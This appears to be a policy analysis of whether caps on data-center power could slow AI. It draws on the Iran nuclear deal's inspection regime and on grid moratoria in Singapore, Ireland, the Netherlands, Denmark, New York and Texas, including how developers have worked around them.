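The United States and China, both nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, have never accepted limits on their own enrichment like those in the Iran deal. Six countries negotiated that deal with a weaker country under heavy sanctions. A cap on data-center power would have to bind the two strongest countries in AI, and no third country could put comparable pressure on either. The Iran deal is therefore good evidence that inspectors can verify such limits, but it gives little reason to expect Washington and Beijing to agree to them.

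The text of the Iran nuclear deal is also evidence against capping megawatts alone. Besides limiting the number of centrifuges, the deal fixed their model, restricted research into better ones and provided for monitoring of the workshops that made them, because a limit on numbers achieves little if each centrifuge can be improved. A power cap alone includes none of these restrictions. The closest counterpart to the deal's limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges is a fixed number of chips of a named model, and the treaty drafts that count chips come nearer to that than a power cap does.

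Declaring sites could also expose them to attack. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and the IAEA's findings preceded both rounds of attacks. Whether or not the accusation is fair, other governments will have noticed it. Under an AI agreement, they would have to declare the locations, floor plans and power supplies of their most important data centers.

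Inspectors can lose their access over even small lapses. In May 2025, two inspectors mistakenly took pages describing the interior of Fordow back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and regretted the oversight, but Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors. In November 2026, Iran objected to a $20 million American reward for information about its nuclear work, arguing that it could tempt inspectors to spy. Rewards for informants are one of the few ways to find small hidden data centers, so a treaty body would have to keep any reward program well separated from its inspection teams.

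Finally, enforcement was slow. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon within a month. Its board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, but referred it to the UN Security Council only in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2015 deal had a faster remedy, since UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party asked for them. But the European parties waited six years after Iran's first violations to ask, and the sanctions returned on September 28, 2025, as Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. The fastest breakout at a 100 MW AI site would take about six months, which is shorter than either of these delays.

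## What pauses on data-center connections have shown

Several governments have paused or rationed new data centers because they were worried about crowded grids, household bills, land and water. None did it to slow AI. Their experience is good evidence of whether a limit on megawatts holds and how developers get around it, but weak evidence of how such a limit would affect AI.

The older pauses are better evidence than those of 2026. Projects approved before a pause can still be opening years later, so the 2026 pauses have had little time to change how many megawatts of data centers are running.

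### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were taking a growing share of the small country's land and electricity. The pause covered sites of any size and lasted until January 2022. Capacity still grew from roughly 1,000 MW in 2021 to more than 1,400 MW in 2024, largely because companies were finishing sites that already had approval. The government told parliament that it had approved 14 data centers with 768 MW of IT power in about five years.

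Since then, Singapore has allocated new capacity in fixed amounts. In July 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four winners from more than 20 proposals, and required a PUE of 1.3 or better. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more, and in December 2025 it opened a second competition, for at least 200 MW. This is probably the closest any government has come to a working power cap. It helps that the state owns most of the land and that the crowded island has little room for private power plants. The awards limit megawatts but let the winners choose their chips.

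Much of Singapore's demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 MW of data centers in 2021. By 2024 the market research firm DC Byte counted more than 1,300 MW there, including sites that were unfinished or only planned. Johor would have grown even without the pause, since it has cheaper land and power and the AI boom began in the same years. Most of the growth came after Singapore had formally lifted its pause, but Singapore had awarded only 80 MW by then, so developers who wanted to be close to its networks and customers had few other options.

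In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, to judge data-center applications by their location and by whether the site could generate its own power or cut its use when supply was short. EirGrid then indicated that new sites in the Dublin area were unlikely to get a connection before 2028. Existing contracts remained in force, and owners kept installing equipment in their data halls. Irish data centers' electricity use still grew by about 75 percent, from about 4.0 TWh in 2021 to 7.0 TWh in 2024, when it made up 22 percent of the country's metered electricity.

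Some Irish developers turned to the gas network and planned data centers with their own power stations. In 2022 the government declared that sites off the electricity grid and running mainly on fossil fuels were against national policy. New rules in December 2025 allowed new data centers to connect to the grid again, but only if they bring generation or storage that can match their demand. That requirement makes sense for a grid operator short of supply, but it would weaken an AI cap because it leaves total power unlimited.

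Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped admitting new data centers in July 2019. A year later Amsterdam began admitting them again but capped growth at about 670 MVA by 2030 (an MVA, or megavolt-ampere, is close to a megawatt here). In February 2022 the national government paused new sites for nine months if they covered more than 10 hectares and needed at least 70 MW. It later made the rule permanent, with exceptions for two municipalities that already had very large data centers. The rule applied only to sites that met both tests, so a 100 MW data center on eight hectares was exempt. A site just under 70 MW was also exempt, and with Rubin chips it could perform nearly 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

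The Dutch and Irish measures did not affect existing agreements, and the national Dutch rule never applied to ordinary data centers. Patria.cz's *Dánsko pozastavuje rozšiřování datových center kvůli přetížení sítě* therefore overstates their scope when it calls them blanket bans. It says both countries later eased them in part.

| Place | Before | After | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
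| Singapore | about 1,000 MW in 2021 | over 1,400 MW in 2024 | operating capacity |
| Johor | about 10 MW in 2021 | over 1,300 MW in 2024 | the later figure includes unfinished and planned sites |
| Ireland | about 460 MW in 2021 | about 790 MW in 2024 | consumption, averaged over the year |

### Denmark's three-month pause

Energinet, Denmark's state-owned grid operator, stopped signing connection agreements in March 2026. Projects had asked for about 60 GW in a country whose demand peaks at about 7 GW. According to TVN24's *Problemy lidera energii odnawialnej. Nowe projekty wstrzymane*, data centers accounted for 14 GW of the requests, compared with 398 MW in operation and another 208 MW under construction. The data centers' requests were 35 times their operating capacity and 11 times the 1,250 MW that the Danish Energy Agency had forecast for 2030 in an earlier study.

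The pause was meant to last three months, or until Energinet had found ways to add capacity. In May, Energinet warned that some very large connections could take five to ten years, as B.T.'s *Nye datacentre kan ikke få adgang til det pressede danske elnet* (2026) reports. A majority in parliament then agreed on an emergency plan, which has been in force since October 12. The plan ranks applicants in four categories: households, small businesses and critical services first; then heavy transport, heating and industry; then batteries; and finally data centers and other large power users.

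In November, Energinet resumed agreements for the first category, about 9 GW. On November 30, it announced that it had no room for new batteries or data centers and could not say when it would. *Batteries and data centres shut out of Danish grid for now* (Green, 2026) puts these two groups at about 23 GW of the queue. The three-month pause for data centers had entered its ninth month with no end date.

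Danish data centers can still grow a great deal. According to Green, 2 GW of new data centers already have a connection or an agreement, about five times the capacity operating this spring. Energistyrelsen points out that data centers never use more than the capacity they have bought and that nobody knows when they will need all of it. To freeze computing at its March 2026 level, Denmark would have had to cancel those agreements or limit how much power their holders could draw.

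Danish law also limits how long such a pause can last. In February, before the pause began, Energistyrelsen's *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero* (2026) advised that grid companies could temporarily pause large connections if they could document a shortage of capacity. A pause without a clear end could amount to refusing access, and European Union law doesn't allow a general or permanent refusal. Operators also can't refuse a customer because of shortages that might arise later. The emergency plan may have given Energinet a stronger legal basis. But a European government that wanted to hold back AI where the grid had spare capacity could not rely on these rules and would need a new law.

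According to the same legal note, when a large factory closes, its unused grid connection has a market value, and other companies try to take it over instead of joining the queue. The agency thought a pause would cover these requests too. The drafters of an AI cap might overlook this route, but they would need the same provision because a cap makes every existing megawatt more valuable.

### New York's one-year pause and Maine's veto

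In May 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said she was not considering a "flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). She ordered one on July 14, the first in any American state. It lasts up to a year, while a state agency studies the effects of data centers on power, water, air and noise.

New York's environmental department must hold permit applications for building or expanding data centers that consume, or can consume, at least 50 MW, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The hold covers applications that were still incomplete on July 14. The phrase "can consume" is close to the wording that the AI Now Institute recommends. Projects that already had permits can go ahead, according to Engadget's *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*.

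The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. These exemptions do little harm in a pause over electricity bills, but exempting research would leave a serious gap in an AI cap, because leading AI developers seem to spend more of their computing on research than on serving customers.

Hochul said that 30 applications were pending. The order probably stops a 500 MW data center in Genesee County, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). That site would draw more power than all the data centers operating in Denmark combined. The order has had no measurable effect on operating capacity so far, because few of the projects it holds up would have opened by now.

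New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It covers data centers of 20 MW or more and exempts only those for public research. It would also add permanent rules, including 90 percent renewable electricity by 2040, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) reported that these rules could also affect existing sites. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

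Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium, in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Because the moratorium never took effect, Maine provides evidence only about the politics of a pause.

### The Texas queue

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted a connection and to approve none until the audit was finished. More than 1,800 projects were waiting, with requests totaling 474 GW (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). ERCOT's record demand is 91 GW, set on July 22 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

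The order applied to data centers of every size and type, including cryptocurrency mines. ERCOT also halted the first joint study of requests above 75 MW, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). But Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) describes three large exceptions: data centers under construction with an approved connection, sites that generate all their own power, and sites in the parts of Texas that other grids serve.

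Some of the delay might have happened without Abbott's order. ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals, and the order changed the timetable and added questions, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026).

Three days after the order, the energy research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20 percent of the American data-center pipeline at risk of delay, and that this share would grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). This is a forecast of how much the pause might affect, and the pipeline includes projects that nobody will build, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of American data-center growth was lost.

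On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits (DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). This part of the pause lasted eight weeks, until November 16, when the state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews after hearing that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centers affect communities. One of the first permits appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. At Epoch AI's estimated construction and equipment costs, $24 billion would pay for about 600 MW.

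Resuming environmental permits did not settle whether data centers could connect to the grid. ERCOT plans to report its findings on December 10, and the utility regulator will discuss them on December 17, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. She takes office on January 19.

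| Place | What the government limited | From what size | Latest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | new data centers, from 2019 | any | fixed amounts awarded by competition |
| Dublin area | grid connections, from 2021 | case by case | rules of December 2025 require generation or storage |
| Netherlands | very large sites, from 2022 | 70 MW and 10 hectares | permanent, with two municipalities exempt |
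| Denmark | grid agreements, from March 2026 | larger connections | data centers last in line, no date |
| New York | state environmental permits, from July 2026 | 50 MW | in force for up to a year; stricter bill unsigned |
| Texas | grid approvals from August 2026, environmental permits from September | any | permits resumed; audit findings due December 10 |
| Maine | new data centers | never took effect | vetoed |

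More pauses may follow. DCD also reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, part of the world's largest cluster of data centers, had voted to pause new applications. At least 15 states besides New York are considering a ban or moratorium, according to the October report by WXXI News.

### Moving to the next jurisdiction

Johor is the best evidence that a limit in one place pushes data centers into another. The evidence on the 2026 pauses so far consists only of predictions, mostly from the industry. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warned in July that a 12-month pause would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. In Denmark, Pernille Hoffmann of the data-center company Digital Realty made the same prediction about the whole Nordic region.

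They may well be right, but displacement matters more to someone who wants to slow AI than to a grid operator. If a 500 MW project leaves Denmark for Sweden, Energinet's problem is solved. Under an AI cap, the move would do nothing to slow AI, since a model trained in Sweden is just as capable. A national pause is thus a much weaker tool for restraining AI than for protecting a grid, and a treaty between two countries would have the same weakness if developers could build in a third.

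Developers can also move their computing farther than users can. A bank in Singapore may need its servers nearby, but a training run can go anywhere that has power, chips and a government that allows it. A local pause would probably push out training before ordinary computing.

### Generating power on site

Texas exempted sites with their own power because the audit was about the grid. The day after the order, Mondaq's legal article *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider ways to begin operating without ERCOT's approval process. Some were already doing so. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, gives the example of a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. Plans like this one show that the exemption covers large projects,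 but they predate the pause, so they don't prove that it caused anyone to switch.

The September halt on environmental permits dealt with on-site generation better, because gas turbines need air permits even if they aren't connected to the grid. New York's order also works through environmental permits, so developers can't easily avoid it by generating power on site. A cap could use the same approach by making both the grid connection and the generator permit depend on the site's total power.

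Texas had trouble carrying out its halt. Within days of Abbott's letter, the environmental agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant to supply data centers, according to a report by two environmental groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. La Nación reports that the groups also found some construction permits still going through. The agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants send paper forms for staff to read. A cap would have the same weakness wherever a computer approves routine permits without checking what the building is for.

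### Requested megawatts and real ones

Casper reports that data centers account for about 90 percent of the 474 GW in the Texas queue, or 427 GW. That is nearly eight times the roughly 55 GW that all the world's data centers averaged in 2025, so the queue can't be a serious forecast. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas utility regulator, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In Denmark, Henrik Hansen, who heads the data-center trade association, likewise expects that many projects in the queue will never be built.

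Developers file too many requests because a place in the queue is cheap compared with a data center. Texas asked most large projects to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to be included in the first joint study. For a 100 MW site, that is $5 million, while building and equipping the site costs around $3.8 billion. A developer can afford to hold several places and build at the one that gets power first. A Texas law now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state, as Kern notes, but the same company may also have requests pending in Ohio or Denmark.

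Draft Texas rules would make it more expensive to withdraw a connection request. A project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20 percent of what remained of its security, according to National Law Review. Developers and some legislators have objected, and regulators may allow larger refunds to shorten the queue, since small ones encourage developers with doubtful projects to keep their places. But large refunds make speculative requests nearly free.

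A treaty should therefore never use requested capacity as its baseline. If governments capped data centers at the capacity companies had requested, Texas alone could expand for decades. Contracted capacity is a better baseline but still too high, as the 2 GW in Denmark shows.

Texas also offers encouraging evidence that data-center owners who ignore a voluntary survey will answer when their power supply depends on it. When the utility regulator surveyed 377 data-center companies about their water and power use, only 28 answered, about 7 percent. After Abbott made a grid connection depend on the answers, ERCOT got responses for 93 percent of 465 projects. The two lists differ, and nobody outside has checked whether the answers are true, but the increase is too large to be a coincidence.

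### Deadlines and early starts

A pause announced in advance gives developers a reason to file early. New York avoided this by setting the cutoff at July 14, the day of the order, so nobody could complete an application between the announcement and the cutoff. But the legislature's bill had been public since June, so cautious developers could have anticipated a pause.

Developers in Texas have nine weeks, from the return of environmental permits on November 16 to Hinojosa's inauguration, to get approvals that she has promised to withhold. The SpaceX permit came early in that period, though the company must have applied well before it. That developers are rushing to beat the deadline is only a reasonable guess so far. If the agency's records show an unusual number of approvals by January, this would be the clearest example of such a rush in any of these cases.

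Negotiators of an AI treaty could not surprise anyone, because talks between governments take months or years and leak. They would have to set the baseline at a past date, such as the day the talks began, and exclude anything approved later. Companies that had spent billions in the meantime would fight this in court.

### Existing sites and new chips

None of these pauses stops the owner of an existing data center from replacing its chips. New York's order covers expansion, but an owner who fits faster chips into the same halls on the same power supply may not need a new permit. The moratorium bill in the US Congress is unusual in banning upgrades.

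A grid operator has no reason to restrict new chips that run on the same power supply, since they add nothing to the load. But they can increase AI computing even within a single pause. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt grew by 34 percent a year. At that rate, it grows by about 11 percent in the four and a half months between Abbott's order and the December 17 meeting.

### What a fair comparison would need

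Measuring the effect of a pause requires knowing what would have happened without it. Comparing capacity before and after isn't enough, because data centers have grown almost everywhere. Singapore's capacity rose by about 400 MW after 2021, but the effect of its pause depends on whether capacity would otherwise have risen by 600 MW or by 2,000 MW.

Comparing a place that pauses connections with its neighbor can overstate the pause's effect, because projects may move from one to the other. Suppose two neighboring states would each have added 500 MW in a year, and a pause in the first moves 200 MW of projects to the second. The first then adds 300 MW and the second 700 MW. An analyst who treated the difference as the pause's effect would report that it cut growth by 400 MW, although the two states together added 1,000 MW, the same as they would have without it.

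A fair comparison group would have grown at the same pace before the pause and be too far away to receive the displaced projects. Tokyo or Sydney would be a better comparison for Singapore than Johor. In Texas, an analyst could compare ERCOT's territory with the roughly 50 counties outside it, but those counties are the obvious place for displaced projects to go, so the analyst would need distant states as well.

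New York's threshold allows a more precise test. Researchers could take the applications pending on July 14, compare those for 40 to 49 MW with those for 50 to 60 MW, and follow both groups until the sites open or fail. They would have to use the sizes in the original applications, because a developer might shrink a 55 MW project to 49 MW to escape the order. With only 30 applications pending, the groups would be very small, and a few unusual projects could decide the result.

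To show that a pause affected AI, researchers would have to count H100-equivalents across all the places a developer could use, and then find out whether the developer trained fewer or smaller models. Measuring megawatts, however accurately, would not be enough. No pause so far has been large enough to make an effect on AI likely, though the Texas pause might have been if it had lasted for years and covered sites with their own power.

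### Regulating specific harms instead

Critics regard all these pauses as blunt because they stop a clean, quiet data center that covers its own costs along with one that drains a town's water and raises residents' bills. To address bills, the state can charge data centers for the grid upgrades they need, and it can limit noise and water use directly. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, accused her of rejecting the world's fastest-growing industry. Reason argues that many of the fears about water and energy are mistaken.

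On September 21, the same day that Abbott halted environmental permits in Texas, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on data centers, which Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026) summarizes. The laws tighten environmental review, require reports on energy and water, and require the utility regulator to keep the costs of serving data centers off other customers' bills. None of them limits megawatts, but one requires owners to report electrical capacity, power usage effectiveness (PUE) and on-site generation, which an inspector would need to check a power cap.

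On utility bills, water and noise, the critics have the better argument if a legislature can pass the rules. Illinois has been trying since the spring. Talks on its 638-page bill broke down again in the fall session, and the bill's House sponsor told reporters that "everything" was still unresolved, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). Supporters of a pause can reply that companies keep building while lawmakers negotiate, and that a pause gives the companies a reason to settle. In July, Tech:NYC opposed Hochul's pause, but by October it called her approach moderate and preferred it to the New York legislature's bill.

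Those who want a pause because they think AI is advancing too fast reply that exempting cleaner data centers would defeat the purpose, which is delay. A data center that pays its own bills, recycles its water and runs on new solar power still trains the same models as a dirty one. Rules on specific harms could even speed AI up by winning over the neighbors, and one of the California laws creates a faster environmental review for projects that qualify.

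The critics can answer that AI has specific harms too, and that a government should regulate dangerous models directly and leave hospitals' servers alone. This would be the better policy if inspectors could see what the chips were doing. The case for limiting power instead depends on how much of that activity inspectors can't see.

People who support the pauses may not be reliable allies for an AI cap. New Yorkers backed Hochul's pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University, but only 2 percent of likely voters in a later Quinnipiac poll called data centers the most important issue in their choice for governor. Most of the arguments for the pauses have been about bills, water and noise. If New York makes data centers pay for the grid and limit their noise, many of those voters will have what they wanted and may see no reason to limit the centers' power use.
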